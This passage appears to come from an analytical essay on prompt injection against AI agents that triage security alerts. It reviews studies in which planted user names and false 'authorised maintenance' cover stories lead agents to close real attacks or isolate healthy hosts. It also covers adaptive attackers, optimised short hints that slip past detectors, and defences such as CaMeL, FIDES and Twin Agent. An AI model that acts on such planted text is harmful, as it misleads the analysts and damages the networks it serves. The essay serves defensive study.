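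Their defence, AIOpsShield, hides text supplied by users before the agent reads the telemetry. During setup, it sends a distinctive string through each of the application's inputs and searches the logs for it. Later, it replaces the values in the places where the string appeared with labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same value. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence, none succeeded. The agent completed 17 of 36 ordinary test runs with the defence, compared with 18 without it.

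Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work on AI-driven SOCs as well. Their defence, AIOpsShield, may transfer less easily, because it assumes that text from users contributes little to the diagnosis. That assumption holds for the password guessing on WEB-7, since 40 failed logins from one address look suspicious even if the accounts appear in the log as "User#1" to "User#40". But in an SQL injection, the attacker's text is the evidence, so hiding it would hide the attack. A SOC could run a conventional detector on the original text first and give the model only the detector's result. It would also have to find every field an attacker can write to, since AIOpsShield does nothing about fields its setup misses.

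### Filters and blocked entries

Another defence is to scan telemetry for planted instructions before the model reads it. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried on their false explanations, two caught none and the third caught 15 percent.

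Koutidis and colleagues report a much better result. Their filter, a language model with a special prompt, caught 94.5 percent of 200 texts planted in log entries, compared with 25 percent for the main model alone. It wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, the researchers took the planted texts from public collections of harmful requests and sometimes disguised them with unusual characters or encoding. Such texts have little in common with false but plausible diagnoses, so the filter would probably catch a smaller share of those. The filter also increased the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

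An attacker could also plant an obvious order in an entry to prevent its analysis, because the main model never sees entries that this filter rejects. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists "denial of analysis" among the results an attacker can achieve through telemetry. The SOC should therefore send blocked entries to an analyst, much as a monitor should pass on an invalid request. A user name that contains orders for a language model is itself good evidence of an attack.

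### Newer models and repeated attempts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two newer Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. The models reviewed alerts from a simulated company based on Google's published infrastructure, with a prompt instructing them to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed texts that resembled instructions had almost no effect. Flash-lite closed one attack case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

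Canale then used another model to play an attacker who sees each verdict and tries again with different text. The successful texts were cover stories that presented the activity as authorised maintenance or a routine health check, and they contained no orders. On the first attempt, the attacker got flash-lite to close 22 percent of the attacks it had previously kept open. Within eight attempts, the figure was 56 percent. For Gemini 4, it was 17 percent on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise it. That is only about four of 24 cases, so the comparison between the models is rough.

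The attacker on WEB-7 can't see the agent's verdict, so the first-attempt figures are more relevant there, and they are still high enough to matter. Telling a model to distrust instructions in a log doesn't help much against a false statement of fact, since the model has to consider factual statements in the log to do its job. Better models may reduce the success rate further, but these attacks may never be fully preventable.

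Even without planted text, the models made many mistakes. In one test, Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages of the system had detected, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. An analyst who later finds a wrongly closed alert may not be able to tell whether an attacker caused the error.

Canale reduced these losses by limiting which alerts the model could close. In the complete system, high-risk alerts go directly to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if it reports a confidence of at least 90 percent. Over three simulated runs, the system detected 127 attacks and sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three new runs. The confidence requirement is the weaker part of this policy because small models that Canale had fine-tuned for the task reported 90 percent on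 every answer.

The attacker who could retry also failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in the complete system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the result supports the earlier suggestion that a SOC should consult a record outside the attacker's control. If someone breaks into WEB-7, a second alert from the network equipment could reveal the intrusion even after a planted user name has corrupted the finding from the login log.

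Canale measured attempts to make attacks look harmless, as did Pandey and Bhujang. An attacker who wants DC-1 isolated must instead make a healthy machine look compromised. Canale's test of automatic containment gives some idea of how often that mistake happens without planted text. About two of the system's 16 actions a day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert, but it contained 17 attacks instead of 32. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage, which would rule out isolating DC-1 automatically.

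## The argument that language models are inherently confusable

Canale's results suggest that better models make planted text less effective but not harmless. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had argued in December 2025 that such text may never become harmless. It based this argument on how language models work, not on tests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compared planted instructions with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that developers have largely learned to prevent. GCHQ does not disclose most employees' surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

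### Parameterised queries and prompts

Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and builds each command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then treats the rest of the typed text as part of the command. This technique, called SQL injection, can let an attacker extract or change a whole database through one field on a web page.

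A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the name apart. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out what the command does. The name arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored, so no characters in the name can change the command.

A prompt is more like the joined-up command. The developer's instructions and the untrusted text form one sequence, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but nothing inside the model enforces that. Developers can label the data, train the model to give their instructions priority, or scan for attacks. In David C's view, all three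 impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, and Hardy proposed doing this by giving the compiler capabilities. David C argues that they can't fully repair a model, so they should expect attackers to mislead it sometimes and limit the consequences. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

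David C writes in one part of the post that the risk can't be mitigated, but elsewhere he writes only that there is "a good chance" it will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection has been. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Without an internal boundary, nobody can guarantee how a model will treat a planted sentence, but the argument doesn't establish whether that sentence will work one time in three or one time in a million.

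### The NCSC's recommendations

The first of David C's four pieces of advice is that developers need to know about prompt injection, and that the people responsible for the risk need to accept that no product will remove it.

The second part, design, matters most. If a model can call tools, designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the response agent in the running example, that means planning for an attacker who can isolate any host in the company. The safeguards should mainly be conventional code that restricts what the system can do, because attempts to keep malicious text away from the model will sometimes fail.

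David C also cites a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

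The limits are severe in a SOC. Whoever types user names into WEB-7's login screen has no privileges at the company, so the rule would take the isolation credential away from the investigation agent, as the split into two agents already does. But the response agent reads a finding based on the same user name. If the rule also covers text that passes through a finding, the response agent loses its privileges too, and no agent can isolate WEB-7 on the basis of its login log. If the rule applies only to the first model, the attacker's claim can still reach an agent with full authority to isolate hosts.

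The third part is to make attacks harder, for example by marking untrusted text. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and against vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection.

The fourth part is monitoring. Developers should record enough to recognise an attack, possibly including every tool call and everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. For example, a request to isolate host 13 when there are only 12 would be a useful warning. However, these records also contain the planted sentence, so if the SOC gives them to another agent to review, that agent reads it too.

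### Whose authority, and for what purpose

Hardy's compiler had two kinds of authority and couldn't specify which one applied to a request, but a model that follows planted text may have only one kind and use it in a way the operating system permits.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a web page could make an assistant leak secrets. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant also fetched metadata that the user never saw, containing instructions to send secrets from its input to the attacker's server. The attack succeeded in about 89 percent of 480 runs. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, safety checks on the assistant's final answer found nothing wrong, because the summary was harmless. The assistant was an easy target, though, because it used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal instructions, and the researchers had put the secrets directly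 into its input.

Lan and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem, except that the assistant is confused about what its principal intended rather than which principal it serves. The user had allowed it to make web requests, and it used that permission for a purpose the user never had in mind.

Tymshare's fix wouldn't help here, because the assistant could correctly state which authority it was using with every request and still leak the secrets. Lan and colleagues found that prompt changes gave limited protection, while controls outside the model, such as a list of permitted domains, were considerably more effective. Such a list can block the attacker's server without anyone having to determine what the user intended.

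### An analyst who may isolate DC-1

A narrower definition comes from Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user here is the authenticated person who started the task. In the example, an employee who is not allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the figures using its own permissions.

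Suppose a senior analyst with permission to isolate any host asks the response agent to contain the attack on WEB-7. The planted user name leads the agent to conclude that the attack comes from DC-1, the domain controller, so it isolates DC-1. Because the analyst had permission to do that, the first condition fails and, by this definition, there is no confused deputy. If a trainee without that permission had made the same request, the agent would be a confused deputy. The attacker, the planted user name and the outage are the same in both cases.

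| Source | Whose lack of permission matters | Senior analyst's request | Trainee's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| David C | The attacker's | Confused deputy | Confused deputy |
| Siu and colleagues | The user's | No confused deputy | Confused deputy |

Each definition suggests a different fix. Siu and colleagues write that the agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That would protect DC-1 when the trainee makes the request, but not when the senior analyst does. It is even less useful when an alert starts the agent automatically, because there is then no user whose permissions the agent could adopt. For a SOC, David C's broader use of the term is more helpful, since an outside attacker never has permission to isolate DC-1.

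Siu and colleagues' separate definition of indirect prompt injection seems to cover the senior analyst's case. An injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. The second condition allows for useful instructions from outside. An agent following a recipe from a website should accept "bake at 350°F", even though nobody has authenticated the website. Isolating a healthy DC-1 does nothing to contain an attack, so following the instruction to isolate it would count as an injection.

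The framework uses an idealised function to determine whether an action serves the task. Real systems can only approximate this function, for example by asking another model. The function receives the proposed action, the user's objective, and a record of what the agent has done and seen so far, but not the actual state of the network. Suppose the agent has seen only WEB-7's log, which would look the same whether DC-1 was compromised or healthy. The function must then give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them. It can do better only if the agent first collects other evidence, such as DC-1's own telemetry.

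Siu and colleagues also discuss a shopping agent that pays with a particular card because of an instruction on a recipe website. They count this as a violation even though the payment serves the task, because only the user may choose which card to use. Yet their combined definition accepts instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the action serves the task, which seems to allow the payment. In the SOC, the stricter rule would prevent an agent from choosing to isolate DC-1 based on a login log, even if isolating it were correct and the log were the only evidence of an intrusion.

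### Why a misleading sentence differs from a parser bug

Developers have fixed many programs that mishandled hostile input, but this does not necessarily mean that they can fix language models too. Programmers can fix a parser bug because they can specify the correct behaviour. When qmail reserved too little memory for a long text, or DenyHosts found a failed login inside a user name, programmers could say what the program should have done and change it accordingly.

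The sentence in WEB-7's user-name field is well-formed, the SSH server handles it correctly, and the log entry has the right format. No specification states what a model should conclude from the sentence.

A developer can train a model to resist a particular false claim, but the next attacker can reword it or invent another. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection in general because it works whatever the attacker types, but no comparable fix exists for a model that has to interpret the text.

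Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave much of the problem unsolved. A model that never obeyed anything it read in a log would still have to judge whether an entry such as "authorised penetration test, approved by the SOC" is true, even though the entry contains no instruction. Databases have the same limitation, since a parameterised query stores a false name as readily as a true one. This matters a great deal in a SOC, because the texts that worked best for Canale and for Pasquini and colleagues were false explanations. David C's argument is mainly about instructions, so it understates the difficulty for an agent whose job is to judge what is true.

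Being influenced by text also makes the model useful. Genuine logs contain remarks about maintenance, tests and faults. An error message might report that a backup failed because a disk was full, and an analyst who ignored such messages would investigate many harmless events. Training can make the model less likely to accept such remarks at face value. But if a real administrator and an attacker write the same sentence, the model can't tell them apart without evidence from another source.

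### How much training has helped

Developers have nevertheless made models much harder to mislead. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. The organisers selected these attacks because they worked against several models. The table gives the probability, in percent, that an attacker succeeds.

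| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through public services that may have had them. Of those, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts.

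Newer models have matched or improved on these results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, the rate was 94.3 percent. A company that runs its own model to keep its logs private should check a model's attack success rate before choosing it.

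The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That result depended on a set of safeguards called auto mode, which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous tool calls. Without it, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking. Even with auto mode, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

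Adaptive attackers, who revise their text after seeing what fails, have defeated many published defences. For this reason, Anthropic warns against relying on fixed collections of attacks and also tests its models against automated attackers that learn from earlier attempts. In coding tasks, such an attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking and 7.03 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers these tests harsher than most real conditions because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try each one 200 times.

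For a SOC, these figures are more informative about misdirected actions than about corrupted findings. Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make an agent do something harmful, whereas an attacker on WEB-7 may only want the verdict "benign". Auto mode's second safeguard wouldn't help there, since a false verdict requires no dangerous tool call. Results also vary by task, and the figures VentureBeat reported come from two settings that are not much like triaging alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

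The model that reads the log may also be less resistant to injected commands than the model whose test results were publicized. A SOC with many alerts has reason to choose a cheap model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Anthropic's larger models on a Gray Swan benchmark, although most of its weakness was in graphical computer use. Sometimes the provider substitutes a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Logs full of attack code could plausibly trigger such a classifier, so a SOC should test the whole service on data like its own.

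### Five alerts and one isolation

The effect of an attack's success rate depends on what the attacker needs. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority succeeded 33 percent of the time when the model had to choose from a list of labels. Suppose a break-in on WEB-7 raises five alerts, all with planted text, and the SOC misses the break-in only if the agent labels all five benign. If the errors are independent, the probability of a miss is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4 percent.

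But the same model reads all five alerts with the same instructions, and the attacker can use the same message each time. If a message works either every time or never, and 33 percent of messages work, the attacker has a 33 percent chance of suppressing all five alerts. The chance can't be higher, because suppressing all five can't be more likely than suppressing one.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose one message in five works 90 percent of the time and the others work 18.75 percent of the time, which keeps the average at 33 percent. The probability of suppressing all five alerts is then 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1875⁵, or about 12 percent, which is 30 times the figure for independent errors.

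Published results suggest that successful attacks cluster. In coding tasks, the automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If its successes had been independent and evenly spread, that number would have been about 27. In computer use, all its successes against the model came from a single scenario out of 14. An earlier model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100.

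An attacker who wants DC-1 isolated needs to succeed only once. Pandey and Bhujang didn't measure actions, but suppose the rate for actions were also 33 percent. With five independent attempts, the probability of at least one wrong isolation would be 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86 percent.

| Attacker's goal | Independent attempts | Message works always or never |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress all five alerts | 0.4% | 33% |
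| Get DC-1 isolated at least once in five attempts | 86% | 33% |

Clustering therefore helps an attacker who wants to hide a break-in and hinders one who wants to cause an outage by getting DC-1 isolated. Attackers also have some control over clustering, since the first can put the same message in every alert and the second can word each attempt differently.

More resistant models reduce both risks, but repeated attempts can raise the second again. At Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 8 percent over 40 independent attempts and about 86 percent over 1,000. An attempt counts only if it is read separately by an agent that can act or whose findings lead directly to action. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but the attacker on WEB-7 is already making dozens of failed logins, and each one can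 carry a new sentence.

An attacker who doesn't care which company is harmed can also attack many companies once each. If 1,000 companies used agents with a 0.2 percent failure rate, one attempt at each would cause two wrongful isolations on average. If failures cluster, that average stays the same, but most messages could fail everywhere while a rare one works at many companies.

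## Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

Repeated attacks can succeed against even a well-trained model, so some designers try to keep text planted by attackers away from the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the basic arrangement.

### Two models and a controller

Willison's design divides an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between the models and executes the tool calls.

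Willison's example is an email, but the same design works for a login log. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of WEB-7's latest log entries. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch them. The controller stores the entries as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller passes the entries to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the analyst. Because the privileged model plans every step without seeing the log's text, an instruction written in the user-name field can't reach it.

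If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the planning model. Any other output could contain a new injection, so the planning model must see only a name that stands for it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. He had also considered having users approve each action, but expected them to click "OK" as fast as they could.

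### CaMeL's plans and labels

Willison's design protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there while still following its plan.

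Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw and designed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to fix it. Google DeepMind published their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request but none of the data.
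2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from the meeting notes keeps their label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against the labels. The policy can allow the call, refuse it or have the user decide.

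The policy might allow the interpreter to email Bob's document only to a trusted recipient. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter must get the user's approval before sending the email, unless the address is on a trusted list.

CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for labels that describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities let their holder use an object. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the planner and can only alter the value of a variable.

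The quarantined model has the easier task, so it can be smaller and cheaper, and a company could run it on its own machines. A SOC could then use an outside provider's best model for planning without showing that provider its logs. But the small model would read the attacker's text, and small models tend to be easier to mislead.

### CaMeL on a benchmark

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks such as handling email, using an online bank and booking travel. It also includes 629 security tests, in which the data returned by a tool contains instructions meant to make the agent carry out an attacker's task.

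CaMeL's developers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests by other researchers support that claim for security but not for usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. *Twin Agent* compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5 percent to zero, but it also reduced the share of completed tasks from 61.9 to 30.9 percent. To save computing time, the researchers had allowed the planning model three attempts instead of the original ten. They put the completion rate with ten attempts at about 35 percent, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the loss.

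Much of CaMeL's security comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with MiMo-v2.5 as the model. With them, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. A SOC that installed CaMeL and postponed writing policies would therefore have little protection against some attacks.

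Somebody also has to write and update those policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's limitations, along with the fatigue of users who must repeatedly approve actions.

Some attacks succeed even with policies in place. Two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had written, and the agent did so. CaMeL's developers consider this outside the threats it should stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a success for the attacker because the quotation contained the text it was searching for. *The LLMbda Calculus* found the same remaining cases in four independent systems and attributes them to a limit of tracking data, not to a weakness in any one design.

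A false summary is a more serious gap for a SOC. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails, one of which tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent carries out every step of its plan and delivers the empty summary, so the attack works without changing the plan. A stricter policy could block the agent from sending anything derived from an untrusted email, but that would block genuine summaries too.

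### A fixed plan for WEB-7

Suppose an analyst asks the investigation agent to fetch the last hour of WEB-7's login log, extract the addresses behind the failed attempts and look them up in a threat-intelligence service. A plan in CaMeL's style could look like this:

```
log = get_login_log("WEB-7", hours=1)
addresses = query_quarantined_model(
    "List the client addresses of failed logins", log,
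    output_type="list of IP addresses")
reports = look_up_addresses(addresses)
show_to_analyst(addresses, reports)
```

The analyst named WEB-7, so that value is trusted. The log is untrusted because the attacker wrote part of it, and the addresses and reports are therefore labeled untrusted too. A policy can still allow the lookup, since looking up an address changes nothing on the company's network.

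The planted user name can make the quarantined model leave out the attacker's address or add DC-1's, so that the analyst sees a wrong list. But the plan contains no call that isolates a host, and nothing in the log can add one. If the plan ended with a call to isolate whichever machine the log identified, the policy could block that call because the machine's name came from an untrusted source.

For this task, a SOC could avoid even the wrong list by having ordinary code read the address field. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of CaMeL's use in companies, recommends such parsers for structured data because they are faster and cheaper than a model. It warns that the delay can exceed ten seconds when the quarantined model processes several items, such as ten emails. It also suggests storing plans known to be safe and reusing them for common requests. Stored plans suit alert triage because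 many investigations of the same type of alert begin with the same few searches.

### When the next search depends on the log

The plan works because its steps are the same whatever the log contains. Costa and colleagues define this property precisely. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state d. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data independent if

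⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence solves the task in every possible state. If there is no such sequence, the task is data dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the data before it can continue.

Few real investigations are data independent after the first searches. If WEB-7's log contains only failed logins, the agent can report them and stop. If it also shows the earlier example's successful login with a backup account, the agent has to find out what that account did, and the results of each search determine the next one.

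A CaMeL plan is a program, so it can contain branches, but the planner would have to write all of them before seeing any evidence. Three possible directions at each of six steps produce 3⁶ = 729 routes, and an intruder may take one that nobody expected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this limitation, since their design patterns provide security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

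A planner can get around the restriction by letting untrusted text determine the agent's next action, but this weakens the protection. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's planner responded by writing a loop with a branch for each tool. The plan itself was fixed, but the file's contents determined which tool ran next, and an attacker's instructions worked in two trials without policy checks. An investigation plan that repeatedly asked the quarantined model which search to run next would likewise let the text in WEB-7's log determine the searches.

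Three other designs give up the strict separation and let some information about the untrusted text reach the planner as it works. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets through answers from a short list. *Twin Agent* allows short hints. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) passes on untrusted text as instructions only after a person approves it.

### Answers from a short list

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the two-model pattern. However, the FIDES planner chooses one tool call, receives the result and then chooses the next, rather than writing a complete program in advance.

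FIDES labels each part of a result as trusted or untrusted. The planner sees the trusted parts, and the software replaces the untrusted parts with variable names. In WEB-7's log, the SOC could label the time, client address and login result as trusted, because the server fills them in, and hide only the user name. The planner would then see that a success followed 40 failures and could decide to investigate that account.

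When the planner needs something from the hidden text, it can ask the quarantined model a question and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software prevents the quarantined model from producing anything else. For instance, the planner could ask whether an error message mentions a file outside the web server's directory. If the answer is yes, the planner can use a second query to extract the file's name into another hidden variable, then search for the file without reading its name.

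The labels also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy might therefore permit an important action after the planner has seen a yes-or-no answer but forbid it after the planner has read free text.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Policies only" means an ordinary agent that tracks labels and follows the policies but hides nothing from its planner. The last column gives the percentage of tasks that are data dependent.

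| Type of task | Undefended | Policies only | FIDES with policies | Data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

The average over the four groups falls from 84 percent without a defence to 50 percent with FIDES. Some of that loss comes from the model mixing up variable names or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

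However, these results don't measure the effect of restricted answers, the feature that matters most for an adaptive investigation. Costa and colleagues considered restricted answers unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks and left them out of the version they tested.

An attacker who controls the quarantined model controls its answers, and ten yes-or-no answers can lead the planner along any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. One answer may be enough if the question is badly chosen. For example, if the planner asks whether the logins on WEB-7 were a scheduled test, a false "yes" could lead it to dismiss an intrusion. The attacker can do this without injecting a prompt. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, and they are right that it can't contain an order to isolate DC-1.

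The trusted fields influence the planner too. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it detected a suspicious transaction. The agent could see only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy because the agent never read the payment's untrusted description. Whoever made the payment still influenced the decision by choosing the amount, much as an attacker on WEB-7 chooses how many logins to attempt.

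### Hints of 100 characters

*Twin Agent*, a 2026 design from researchers at UC Berkeley and the University of Chicago, lets the planner receive ordinary sentences but keeps them short. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't carry out privileged actions. Only a Safe Agent can do that, and it never reads the text directly. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark.

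The hint can be short because the Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far. It has to supply only what is missing for the next action. The paper expresses this as an optimisation problem:

minimise Δ(πₛ(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), subject to length(H) ≤ b.

Here T is the trusted text, U the untrusted text, I the history of the task and H the hint. π gives the action an undefended agent would choose after reading everything, πₛ gives the Safe Agent's action, Δ measures how much the two actions differ, and b is the length limit. The system uses two prompts instead of solving this problem mathematically. One tells the Explore Agent to send only missing facts, and the other tells a model to check each hint for an injection.

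The formula also reveals a weakness for security work, because it treats the undefended agent's action as the ideal. If a false explanation in WEB-7's log would convince an undefended agent, the hint that best satisfies the formula also convinces the Safe Agent.

The benchmark results are nevertheless much better than CaMeL's. The table gives percentages of tasks completed and of attacks that succeeded.

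| Benchmark and model | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, Twin Agent | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 97.0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 0.1 |
| Customer and finance tasks, GPT-5.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

On the software repair tasks, a version that allowed no communication from the quarantined side repaired nothing, because the bug descriptions were in the untrusted text. When that side could send hints of up to 100 characters, the repairs cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent.

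These attacks used fixed texts, so the researchers also built a stronger one for the software repairs. They optimised short hints to make the Safe Agent add a secret code to a file or delete the file. They then planted an instruction in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. When they tested this instruction separately, the Explore Agent always obeyed. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 complete runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11, or 4.7 percent of all complete runs. None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, so chance plays a large part. They count any success as a security failure and offer no formal guarantee.

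In one of the 11 runs, the hint was a claim that a file failed to load because required text was missing from its end, with no order to add it. The Safe Agent treated this as a fact about the bug, looked for the file, searched the repository for evidence of the requirement, and eventually added the text.

The same approach would work in a SOC. A limit of 100 characters rules out elaborate stories but still allows about 657 bits, and "The failed logins on WEB-7 come from DC-1, which is compromised." takes only 64 characters. A software agent can at least check a hint against a repository it trusts. To check this claim, an investigation agent would need telemetry from DC-1 that the attacker on WEB-7 couldn't influence.

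### Text that a person approves

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, a system that replaces untrusted text with labels such as #DATA0. A trusted agent plans with these labels, and an untrusted agent reads the text behind them. If the trusted agent has to follow instructions in the text, or use them to choose its next step, it can request the original text. PFI then shows the user the text and its source, and passes the text on only if the user approves.

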